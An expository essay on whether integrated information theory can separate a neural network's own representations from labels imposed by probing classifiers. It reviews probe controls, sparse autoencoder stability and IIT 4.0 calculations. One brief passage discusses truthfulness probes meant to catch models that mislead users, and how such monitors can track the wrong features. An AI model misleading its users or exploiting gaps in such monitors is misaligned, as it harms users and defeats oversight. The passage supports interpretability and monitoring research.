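# Can integrated information theory tell a neural network's own representations from labels imposed by probes?

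## What would it mean for a representation to belong to the network rather than to the observer?

To probe an artificial neural network, a researcher picks a property of the network's inputs, such as whether a word is a noun, and trains a small second model to predict that property from the network's internal activity. Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since developed with colleagues. According to IIT, the state of a physical system can have a meaning for that system, regardless of what an outsider can read from it. Probing and IIT come from different fields, and researchers have rarely connected them, but both raise the same question. When an outsider reads a property from a system's internal state, did the property belong to the system, or did the outsider supply it?

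### Reading parts of speech off a language model

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, which is its activation for that input. In a language model, the bottom layer receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the top layer predicts the next token. The activations of a layer form a long list, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta that is small by current standards, the list has 4,096 entries for every token.

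A language model's basic training consists of predicting text, and nobody tells it what a noun is, but its activations may still contain information about nouns. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for this information. They ran 14,353 English sentences through Llama, with every word tagged as one of 17 parts of speech, and recorded the activations at layer 30, close to the output. For each tag, they trained a classifier to distinguish tokens with that tag from all the others.

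The simplest such classifier multiplies each of the 4,096 activations by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the token is, say, a noun. Training compares each probability with the tag in the collection and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, while the language model itself stays frozen. Researchers then test the classifier on text that wasn't used in training. For their main results, Bondielli and colleagues gave the classifiers a list of about 130,000 numbers, mostly zeros, which another network called a sparse autoencoder computes from the 4,096 activations. They used the raw activations as a baseline. The classifiers recovered most tags well. They did better on punctuation and closed classes, such as determiners, than on open classes, where they did best on nouns and verbs.

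A classifier of this kind is a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the network and the probe learn different tasks from different datasets, and only the network's frozen activations link them. The label "noun" comes from the probe's dataset, and linguists chose the 17 tags. A researcher with other interests could train a probe for words of Latin origin, or for words that contain the letter "e", and might well succeed.

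The weights of a successful plain probe for nouns pick out a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction, supposedly stands for. (Directions have largely replaced units in this role because a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.) *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word "feature" only when the structure in the activations both predicts the concept and makes a causal difference to what the model does. A probe on its own shows only that the structure predicts the concept, which by this standard is not enough to say that the model has a noun feature.

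### Decodable, used, meaningful

Suppose someone reports that layer 30 represents nouns. On the weakest reading, this means that the label "noun" is decodable, so an outside observer can predict it from the activations. A flexible enough probe can learn arbitrary labels, so careful researchers compare its score on the real labels with its score on random ones. Even with this control, decodability is a claim about what an observer can do. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard objection that correlations are easy to find and do not guarantee that the system represents the thing in question.

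A stronger reading is that a representation belongs to the network when the network uses the information in it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a case where a probe could decode information that the network did not use. They trained tiny two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched. The depth of a position is the number of brackets open at that point, so in ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A probe could read depth from the activations, though far from perfectly, and on the harder versions of the task its predictions correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the networks' accuracy. The networks depended instead on a single link of attention, the mechanism through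 which one position in the text draws on earlier ones. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with little more than one for a random link.

"Unused" needs a qualification, because further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicate that the decoded directions do help determine where the attention goes. A direction can therefore look unused under one intervention and used under another. The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses also matters in practice, because researchers train probes for truthfulness in the hope of catching a model that misleads its users. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features closest to a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behavior, so someone who relied on such a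 probe might be monitoring the wrong features.

The third reading is that the state means "noun" for the network, which may require more than use. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an example. BERT, an older language model, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the error by saying that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Harding argues that this explanation works only if the activations carry information about parts of speech, the rest of the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding calls these conditions Information, Use and Misrepresentation. The first two match "decodable" and "used".

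All of this takes the labels as given. The network might instead use a category of its own, such as "word that can close off a phrase that began with *the*", which in ordinary text picks out almost the same words as "noun". Removing the direction would hurt the network's performance under either description, so the test shows that the network uses something in its state but doesn't fully establish what that something represents. Harding acknowledges that the framework covers only representation by a system's components, in a deliberately thin sense, and sets aside representation by a subject as a whole. One can reasonably stop there, since the thin sense is enough to explain BERT's mistake in the waltz example, but that leaves open whether the category was the network's or the observer's.

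### Meaning as feeling

IIT starts from properties that it attributes to every experience, such as existing for the one who has it and coming as one whole, and sets out what a physical system must be like to match them. These requirements concern the causal power that the system's parts have over one another. If a system meets them, the theory identifies both its experience and the meaning of its state with a structure built from that causal power, called a Φ-structure. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) write in *Shannon information and integrated information* that "the feeling is the meaning," and they accept the consequence that there is no meaning without feeling. The theory is influential and much disputed. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are somewhat sympathetic to it, note in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has yet computed its central quantity for any real physical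 system.

Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) argue in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* that a stimulus only triggers a state in the brain, and the brain's own connections determine what that state means. They reject the usual account of perception, in which light from a tree brings information into the brain, which processes it to extract the meaning. If the same state arose in a dream, with no tree present, it would mean the same thing. The environment helped shape the brain's connections through evolution and learning, but on this view that history is not part of what a state means now.

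### The tree's shadow

Neuroscientists do something similar to probing when they record brain activity and train decoders to recover what a person sees or intends. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi object that a variable may be decodable from the brain and meaningful to the scientists without being meaningful from the brain's own point of view. They note in a footnote that we can tell the time of day from the length or direction of a tree's shadow, but this does not mean that the shadow encodes time for the tree.

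The tree's shadow is an easy example because the tree makes no use of it, so an ordinary test of use would give the same result without a theory of consciousness. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also give a better example, blood pressure. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem constantly track and correct it, so the body uses the information. Yet this regulation happens without any feeling and so, according to IIT, without any meaning for the person. The two researchers make the same argument about the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Movements, sensations and even emotions can be decoded from it, but a person can lose it entirely with little change in experience.

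So according to IIT, there is a distinction between intrinsic meaning and extrinsic stimulus that neither decoding nor use establishes. A part-of-speech probe seems much like a decoder applied to the cerebellum. It succeeds, but its success doesn't show whether the state has that meaning for anyone except the person reading it. Can IIT's distinction be used to separate probe results that reflect the network's own features from those that reflect labels imposed by researchers?

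### A stimulus is not a label

The definition of "stimulus" used by Mayner and colleagues poses an initial obstacle. They mean the state of the sensory interface, which is the part of the surroundings that acts directly on the system. For a language model, the natural counterpart is the string of input tokens. "Noun" is not in that string, but is a category the researcher uses to sort tokens. IIT distinguishes what a state means from what triggered it, whereas the worry about probes concerns the difference between what a state means and what somebody calls it. One could show beyond doubt that the token "dog" triggered a state and still not know whether "noun" is any part of what the state means.

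In a supplement on ordinary information theory, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe an observer who divides a set of pictures into those with faces and those without, which is in effect a probe's label. Four equally likely pictures might be arranged in a ring, with each leading at random to one of two neighboring internal states, so that any state could have come from either of two adjacent pictures. If the two pictures with faces are adjacent, the internal state carries half a bit of the one-bit label "face or no face". With a different mapping from pictures to states, it can carry the whole bit, although the channel's capacity is the same. If the observer keeps the original mapping but groups opposite pictures together, the state carries no information about the label. How well the states encode the label therefore depends on how the observer divides the pictures. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi present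 this mathematics of messages as a contrast to their own theory. They come close to the probing question but do not ask when an observer's division of the inputs coincides with one that the system makes for itself, which is what the question depends on.

IIT and probing differ in two further ways. First, as Belinkov notes, training a probe amounts to estimating how much information the activations carry about the label on average, over many inputs, whereas IIT analyzes one system in one state. Applying IIT to probes would therefore require saying what the thousands of different states that a probe tags as "noun" must have in common, within the network's own causal structure, for the tag to count as the network's. Second, Mayner and colleagues hold that an activity pattern has no meaning by itself and gets its meaning from the connections. A probe reads only activations, so if IIT is right,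 no probe could settle the third claim, however accurate it became. The evidence would have to come from the connections.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed IIT's distinction as a test for probed features, though some work comes close. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) examines how far the wiring of small digit-recognizing networks determines what their units represent. It mentions IIT among the theories that require such definiteness, but it measures ambiguity, the uncertainty that remains over possible interpretations of a representation. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts integrated information and claims about a network's circuits (the components that carry out a given task) under one theory of measurement. It addresses how many interventions are needed to establish either, not what the network represents.

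Zaeemzadeh and Tononi remark that, if one insists on talking of codes, IIT offers the ultimate recipe for decoding intrinsic meaning, because it specifies which units to read, at what scale, and how to unfold the structure they support. They have brains in mind. In their view, digital computers have the wrong architecture for consciousness, so even if a description of a burning house could be decoded from the memory of a machine that behaves just like a person, it would mean nothing to the machine. Taken at face value, this implies that no probe of a network running on ordinary chips finds meaning that belongs to the network, so the theory cannot distinguish the noun probe from the letter-"e" probe. A finer answer would require applying the theory to the pattern of influence among the network's units and ignoring the chip. IIT's proponents would probably resist that step, since the theory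 ties meaning to the causal power of physical things.

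## How can a probe find a label that the network does not represent?

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and Barez and colleagues credit those years with a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Each entry in such a catalogue, for instance "layer 30 carries parts of speech", rests on the accuracy of some probe. High accuracy can mislead in four ways:

1. The probe learns the label itself, so its accuracy reflects its own training more than the network's.
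2. The activations carry the information, but the network does not use it.
3. The probe reads something else that goes along with the label in the data.
4. Several incompatible readings fit the activations equally well, and the fit alone favors none of them.

A probe can succeed for both reasons at once. For example, a noun probe's accuracy might come partly from a memorized word list and partly from information that Llama never uses.

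### (1) The probe learns the label itself

Suppose the activations at some position encoded only which word is there. A probe could still memorize each word's part of speech during training, such as noun for "dog" and determiner for "the". Many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so the probe would score well even if the activations contained no information about grammar.

To expose this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second job that only memorization could solve. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. They drew the random tags from the same 45 as the real ones, with similar frequencies. No pattern in English links the words to these tags, which means the network can't have picked up the pairing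 from its own training. They then defined the selectivity of a probe:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. One probe was linear, meaning that it only weighs the activations and adds them up. The others were small neural networks with one hidden layer. These are their results, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
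|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Out of 1,000 words, the linear probe tags 972 correctly and the large hidden-layer probe tags 973. On the random tags, they get 712 and 928 right. The larger probe therefore gets one more real tag right but 216 more random ones, so its tiny advantage on real tags is little evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did.

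When selectivity is low, a probe's score is no longer a reason to think the network represents the label. But selectivity doesn't measure how much of the score comes from memorization. A probe that can memorize random tags may not have memorized the real ones, which follow patterns and take fewer examples to learn.

The interpretation also wrongly assumes that, because random tags can't be in the activations, control accuracy depends only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. Resetting the parameters lowered accuracy on the random tags from 69.6% to 45.7% for a hidden-layer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. This is probably because a probe has to identify a word to predict its random tag, and trained activations make words easier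 to identify.

In a method that Li and colleagues devised, GPT-2 answers the tagging question after a learned prompt. On the reset network, this method did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, so it seemed to learn very little by itself. By that control it was the best of the three methods, but it had the lowest selectivity on the trained network. There is no obvious reason to trust selectivity over the comparison with a reset network.

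A more general argument comes from information theory. Write X for the input text, H for the activations that the network computes from it, and Z for the label. The mutual information I(Z;H) measures, in bits, how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. Since the network computes H from X alone, H can't contain more about the label than the text does:

I(Z;H) ≤ I(Z;X)

If the network has lost no information, someone could in principle reconstruct the text from the activations. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, so the activations carry exactly as much information about nouns as the sentence itself does. The same is true for Latin origin or the letter "e". Hewitt and Liang conclude that a sufficiently expressive probe, given enough data, can learn any task from such activations. If the network has discarded some information, a strong enough probe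 still recovers whatever is left.

Belinkov describes how Pimentel and colleagues accepted this in 2020 and recommended the most complex probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information. That is consistent if the aim is to measure information, but the measurement is mostly about English and how much of the text is preserved at a given layer. It doesn't show whether the network separates nouns from other words, because the probe may be doing that.

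For that reason, many researchers care more about how easily a probe can extract the label. Voita and Titov, whose work Belinkov's review also covers, measure the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorize a lot makes the code longer, even when its final accuracy is high.

### (2) The information is present but unused

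Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested in 2021 whether a network encodes properties that its task doesn't require. As Belinkov recounts, they built training sets in which every example had the same value of some property. For example, a network might learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another by training only on sentences in the present tense. Telling tenses apart can't improve its answers, so one would expect it not to learn the distinction. Ravichander and colleagues found that a probe could still learn to predict the property from the activations of networks trained this way.

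Tense is visible in the words, and a network that processes the words tends to pass much of the information in them from layer to layer. An untrained network does this too, although it has not learned to use that information. Li and colleagues' hidden-layer probe tagged 47.9% of words correctly on the randomly reset GPT-2, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. On the trained GPT-2, the probe tagged 94.0% correctly.

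Many researchers therefore also run their probe on a randomly initialized copy of the network and use the score there as the baseline. In this example, about 35 of the points above guessing don't depend on GPT-2's training. The comparison doesn't show whether those points come from the probe's own learning or from information that random layers pass along.

Even if a probe reads a label more accurately from a trained network than from a copy with random weights, the trained network may not use the label, just as the bracket networks did not need the directions from which a probe read nesting depth. Showing that a network uses a label requires tests that change its activations.

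### (3) The probe reads something correlated with the label

For parts of speech, the obvious correlate is the word itself. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo and found that a linear probe scored 97.2% on the lower layer and 96.6% on the higher. Accuracy alone would suggest that the lower layer represents parts of speech slightly better, but the higher layer had greater selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from the lower layer, and word identity predicts the tag quite well.

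A clearer case comes from attempts to detect whether a language model has already seen the questions on a test. If it has, its score partly reflects memory. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model's activations to tell seen texts from unseen ones. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines what that probe actually detected.

On the WikiMIA benchmark, the probe ranked the seen text above the unseen text in 69.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. But WikiMIA separates seen from unseen texts by publication date, so the two groups also differ in topic and style. Das and colleagues had shown that a classifier with no access to the model can tell the groups apart well. A probe could succeed by detecting the topic, which is certainly in the activations.

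The control is to take both groups from the same source. Oren and colleagues had trained models on part of a dataset, which made this comparison possible. In it, the probe scored 54.0 and 51.9 for duplication counts of one and two. The earlier high score therefore came from the comparison that contained the confound. Topic may not explain all of that score, though, since so few exposures may leave little to detect.

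Braun requires that someone who sees only the texts be unable to sort them better than chance, and measures how much the probe adds to a classifier built on surface differences. Under this protocol, none of the audits showed contamination, even in models that had been deliberately contaminated. The only result that had looked significant had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty of the correction. Because the protocol missed known contamination, its negative results are weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Braun leaves open whether language models have a direction for familiarity at all.

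Such controls also cover only correlates somebody has thought of. For example, researchers could test a noun probe on words like "walk", which can be nouns or verbs, so that the word alone doesn't determine the tag. But its position in the sentence or the preceding word might still determine it.

### (4) Several readings fit equally well

Sparse autoencoders look like a way around imposed labels, because nobody gives them any. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … dₘ, usually many more than the activations have entries, and approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

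x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training reduces the error of this reconstruction while keeping nearly all the weights z at zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its weight, a learned feature. They name a feature by looking at the texts that give it a large weight, usually with the help of another language model.

The preference for zeros is supposed to settle which of several otherwise equally good descriptions to use. A point at (1, 1) on one pair of axes is at about (1.41, 0) on a pair turned by 45 degrees. Both pairs of coordinates can describe the point exactly, but the second has only one nonzero number. If a network builds its activations from a few features at a time, a search for sparse descriptions might find those features.

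One check is to run the same method on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used it to judge which marked words activated the feature. In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the input to a trained model with fresh noise for every token, so the measure does not give every feature a high score.

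Heap and colleagues attribute this to the sparse structure of text, in which most concepts are absent from most sentences, and suggest that random layers preserve or even strengthen that structure. However, features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in the deeper layers, which hints that they are more abstract. They argue that a feature with a clear description could have come from the text, but don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

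In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead put the randomness into the autoencoder. In one version, they kept every direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). This version nearly matched a normal autoencoder on interpretability, at 0.88 against 0.90, and on a test in which researchers edit the model's answers through the features. The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a direction at 0.8 from its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions. When they froze the directions completely, reconstruction got much worse.

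They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether autoencoders recovered them. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the features it identifies are wrong.

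Training autoencoders from different random starting points, called seeds, can also produce different lists of features from the same network and data. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose in which two autoencoders for Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders from three seeds on the smallest Pythia model and called a feature stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 features active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. In the last setting most features had stopped activating, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. This model's activations have only 512 entries, so 256 active features is hardly a sparse description, and the sparsity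 requirement may be too weak to favor one set of axes over another.

Sparse autoencoders agree on more features when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one configuration, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. They also prove that the features must eventually match under certain conditions, but one condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is in doubt here. They mention work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggesting that unstable features cluster in small subspaces that do recur. If so, autoencoders trained from different random seeds find the same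 subspaces but different directions within them, and researchers attach labels to the directions.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It proves that if activations are exactly sparse combinations of a fixed set of features, and the inputs are varied enough, then no other equally economical set describes them exactly. The theory predicts that autoencoders should find the most common features first and keep them as the autoencoders get larger. In two large models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger ones, which had up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance,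 the figure never exceeded 15%.

Peng and colleagues varied size and data but did not compare seeds at a fixed size, so their results don't contradict the seed studies. Together, the studies suggest that a core of common features recurs across runs, but a long tail of rarer ones does not. A feature that recurs is much less likely to be an accident of a single run, but it could also recur because the text is the same, as the random Pythia models show.

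### Does it help if the probe is linear?

The probes that did best in Hewitt and Liang's experiments were linear, and a common defense of probing is that a linear probe is too simple to compute the label itself. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this defense weakens as networks get wider.

Take an untrained network with d outputs. Each output is a random nonlinear function of the input. Many smooth quantities can be written as a weighted average over such functions, so a weighted sum of d random outputs approximates them. For k quantities, the expected squared error is at most

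k K² R² / d

where K limits the size of the random functions and R measures how complicated the quantities are. As d grows the error goes to zero. The network has done the nonlinear work by accident, and the probe only has to find the right weights. With enough random outputs, then, a linear probe will find almost any smooth quantity in a network that has learned nothing.

A linear probe can therefore succeed on two very different kinds of network. In what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the labels account for most of the variation in the activations. In a "kernel machine", the labels are one of many possible readouts, and most of the variation is unrelated to them. To distinguish the two, Kutluozen and colleagues propose reversing the probe to predict the activations from the labels, then measuring the share of variance explained (R²). Suppose the activations consist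 of 2 numbers that are the labels and 98 unrelated numbers that vary just as much. The ordinary probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse probe has an R² of only 2/(2 + 98) = 0.02.

Two other tests accompany this one. The spectral concentration test checks whether the labels align with the directions in which the activations vary most, and the transfer test checks whether a probe trained on one kind of input works on another.

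In a simulation with two hidden coordinates and networks 1,024 units wide, the forward R² was 1.000 with or without training, so an ordinary linear probe would have decoded the coordinates from every network. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for untrained networks, 0.78 for trained ones, and 0.99 for those trained with a penalty on large weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real vision models, chiefly DINOv3, which learns from images without labels. The probes had to recover the positions of four people and two animals in cartoon scenes. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.88 on the trained network and 0.33 on a random copy. When they tuned the probe separately for each network, R² rose to 0.66 on the random copy but only to 0.91 on the trained one, so a carelessly run baseline can exaggerate the effect of training. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random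 one. In one of the two drawing styles, the positions took up about 35% of the largest share that any linear image of them could have, against 5% in the random network. Probes trained on one style kept part of their accuracy on the other, and the trained network's lead over the random copy did not shrink. Training clearly added structure related to position, but that structure is far from dominating the activations.

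These tests can also mislead on simpler images. On dSprites, a collection of single shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09, even though ordinary probes worked better on the trained network. Position and size explain much of the pixel variation in such images, and an untrained network's activations stay close to the pixels, so a high reverse score can come from the images rather than from training.

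A low score is also hard to interpret, because a network could keep an important feature in a direction with little variance, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. They have not tried the tests on language models, where this problem would matter even more. Language models have to keep track of so many things that part of speech would account for only a small share of the variance in their activations, whether or not the category is the model's own. The paper's argument about linear probes seems right to me, but the share of variance that a label occupies is not a good measure of whether the label belongs to the network or to the probe.

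### What a well-controlled probe can establish

Suppose the noun probe on Llama passes every available check. It is linear, highly selective, and far outperforms an equally well-tuned probe on a randomly reset Llama. It also works on words like "walk" and on kinds of text that were not in the probe's training set. This would be good evidence that training has made the difference between nouns and other words available at layer 30, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and that the probe does more than look words up in a list.

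Knowing this allows researchers to compare layers, or to follow when a distinction becomes available during training. It may also be enough for a monitor that warns of some state in a model. A monitor only has to predict the label reliably, so it can use a correlate if the correlation holds in the situations where the warning matters. The WikiMIA case shows how easily such a correlation can disappear. A failed linear probe is less informative because, as Braun notes, it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

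Refining these controls will not distinguish "noun" from another category that covers the same words. If two labels classify every example the same way, they produce the same training data, the same probe and the same score, so we need something other than the probe's accuracy to choose between them.

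## How does integrated information theory fix meaning from within a system?

IIT's procedure needs only the system's current state and a full account of how the system's units influence one another. Unlike a probe, it uses no dataset or labels. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in detail.

### From experience to requirements on units

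IIT takes it as certain that experience exists. Its five axioms are properties that every conceivable experience supposedly has, and each has a corresponding postulate about what the physical units behind the experience must be like. IIT defines physical existence as "cause-effect power", the ability to change other things and be changed by them.

| Property | Axiom: every experience | Postulate: the units must |
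|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | have causes and effects among themselves |
| Information | is this specific one | pick out a specific cause and a specific effect |
| Integration | is one whole | do so in a way that doesn't reduce to separate parts |
| Exclusion | is definite, containing neither less nor more | form one definite set, at one scale |
| Composition | has a structure | include subsets with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

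For example, someone who wakes up and sees a white wall and a bed doesn't experience the left half of the scene separately from the right half (integration), and the experience doesn't include the wall behind their head (exclusion). The first four postulates determine which units belong to the system, and the fifth determines what their state means.

### The transition probability matrix

The first step is to build a transition probability matrix by setting the system to each of its possible states in turn and recording the probability of every state that can follow. Observation alone would not be enough, because a third unit can make two units rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

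The smallest useful example has two units, A and B, that are either on or off. At every step, each copies the state the other had a moment ago:

| State imposed on (A, B) | Next state of (A, B) |
|---|---|
| off, off | off, off |
| off, on | on, off |
| on, off | off, on |
| on, on | on, on |

Every transition here has probability 1. Suppose that both units are on now.

When the candidate system is only part of a larger network, the procedure treats the remaining units as background. It averages over the states they could have been in, given the current state of the whole network, so that their influence doesn't count as the system's own.

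### Intrinsic information

The current state s makes some next states more likely than they would be by chance. For a possible next state x, IIT defines the intrinsic effect information as

ii_e(s, x) = p(x | s) × log₂ [ p(x | s) / p(x) ]

The term p(x | s) comes from the matrix, and p(x) is the average probability of x over all possible current states, equally weighted. The logarithm measures how much the current state raises the probability of x above this average. The factor in front reduces the result when the probability is spread over several next states.

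A similar formula covers the past. For a possible earlier state y,

ii_c(s, y) = p(y | s) × log₂ [ p(s | y) / p(s) ]

where p(y | s) is the probability that y came before s if all earlier states were equally likely to begin with. The procedure selects the x and the y with the highest values. In IIT's vocabulary, these are the effect and the cause that the current state "specifies".

When both copying units are on, they are certain to both be on at the next step. By chance, this would happen one time in four, so the intrinsic effect information is 1 × log₂(1/0.25) = 2. The cause side gives the same value. IIT measures both in "ibits" because the factor in front of the logarithm makes them behave differently from ordinary bits.

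*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) shows how much that factor matters. Its example starts with four deterministic units, which have 4 ibits in each direction. If one unit follows its rule only 60% of the time, the logarithm falls only from 4 to 3.26, but multiplying by 0.6 brings the total to just under 2. In another version, all four units stay deterministic but two share the same rule. Two different pasts can then lead to the same present, and the cause information drops to 1.5 ibits.

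### System integrated information (φ_s)

Two units that each copy only themselves also have 2 ibits of intrinsic information, although they have nothing to do with each other. To tell them apart from the pair that copies each other, IIT cuts the system into parts and measures the loss. A cut replaces the severed connections with noise, so the receiving unit behaves as if the sender were equally likely to be in any state. For a cut θ, the loss on the effect side is

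φ_e(θ) = p(x | s) × log₂ [ p(x | s) / p_θ(x | s) ]

where x is now the effect that the state specifies, and p_θ is its probability after the cut. The loss on the cause side, φ_c, has the same form. The smaller of the two counts.

Suppose we sever the link from B to A. B will still be on at the next step because it copies A, but A is now equally likely to be on or off. The probability that both will be on falls from 1 to 0.5, so the loss is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 ibit. Severing both links lowers the probability to 0.25, a loss of 2 ibits. The losses are the same on the cause side.

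To find the system's weakest point, IIT compares the losses that different cuts cause. Cuts that sever few connections tend to cause little loss, so IIT divides each loss by the largest loss that the same cut could cause in any system. Marshall and colleagues prove that this maximum equals the number of possible connections that the cut severs. The cut with the lowest ratio is the "minimum partition", and the loss across it before division is the system integrated information, φ_s.

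For the copying pair, severing one link gives a ratio of 1/1 and severing both gives 2/2, so all the cuts tie. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the largest loss before division, which makes φ_s equal to 2 ibits; the opposite rule would make it 1. The two units that copy themselves have a φ_s of zero, because separating them changes nothing.

The theory allows cuts that sever connections in only one direction, because a unit that receives influence from the others but returns none is not part of the whole. A network without loops can always be cut this way without effect, so its φ_s is zero.

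### Choosing the complex

Many overlapping sets of units can have a φ_s above zero. In IIT, a complex is a set whose φ_s is higher than that of every set it overlaps with. In a three-unit example by Albantakis and colleagues, φ_s is 0.17 for the units a and B, 0.13 for all three units, and 0.04 for a alone. The pair is therefore the complex, which excludes the third unit even though that unit interacts with them.

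Marshall and colleagues applied the search to a network of eight units and found three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φ_s = 0.49), a cluster of five units (0.12), and a noisy pair (0.06). A complex therefore doesn't need a high φ_s, only a higher one than any overlapping candidate. The cluster of five also shows how a weak point keeps φ_s low. Its strong connections form a ring, and when the researchers added its units one by one, φ_s stayed low until the fifth unit closed the ring.

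The same competition determines the scale, or grain. The units of a brain could be neurons or groups of neurons, and a time step could last a few milliseconds or a second. IIT selects the combination of unit and time step with the highest φ_s.

### Distinctions, relations and the Φ-structure

Once the complex is known, the procedure works out what the complex's state means by examining every subset of its units. For each subset in its current state, it uses formulas like those above to find the cause and the effect within the complex that the subset specifies most irreducibly. The smaller of the two irreducibility values is φ_d. If φ_d is above zero, the subset together with its cause and effect is a distinction.

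In the copying pair, the fact that A is on has a cause (B was on one step earlier) and an effect (B will be on one step later). Each measures 1 ibit, so the φ_d of A's distinction is 1 ibit. B's distinction is the same with A and B swapped. The two units together add no further distinction, because their joint effect splits without loss into A's effect on B and B's effect on A.

A distinction counts only if its cause and effect agree with those of the complex as a whole. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi suggest that this matters in binocular rivalry, where each eye sees a different picture and the person is aware of only one at a time. Many neurons still carry information about the unseen picture, which a decoder could pick up. But their states may conflict with the state that the complex specifies, in which case their activity would mean nothing to the person.

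Distinctions are bound by relations when their causes or effects involve the same units in the same state. To measure a relation, IIT divides the φ_d of each distinction by the number of different units in its cause and effect, takes the smallest result, and multiplies it by the number of units where they overlap:

φ_r = units in the overlap × smallest φ_d per unit

In the copying pair, the distinction for A concerns only B, and the distinction for B concerns only A, so the two don't overlap. But each distinction's cause and effect involve the same unit in the same state, and IIT counts this as a relation of the distinction with itself. Each self-relation has a φ_r of 1.

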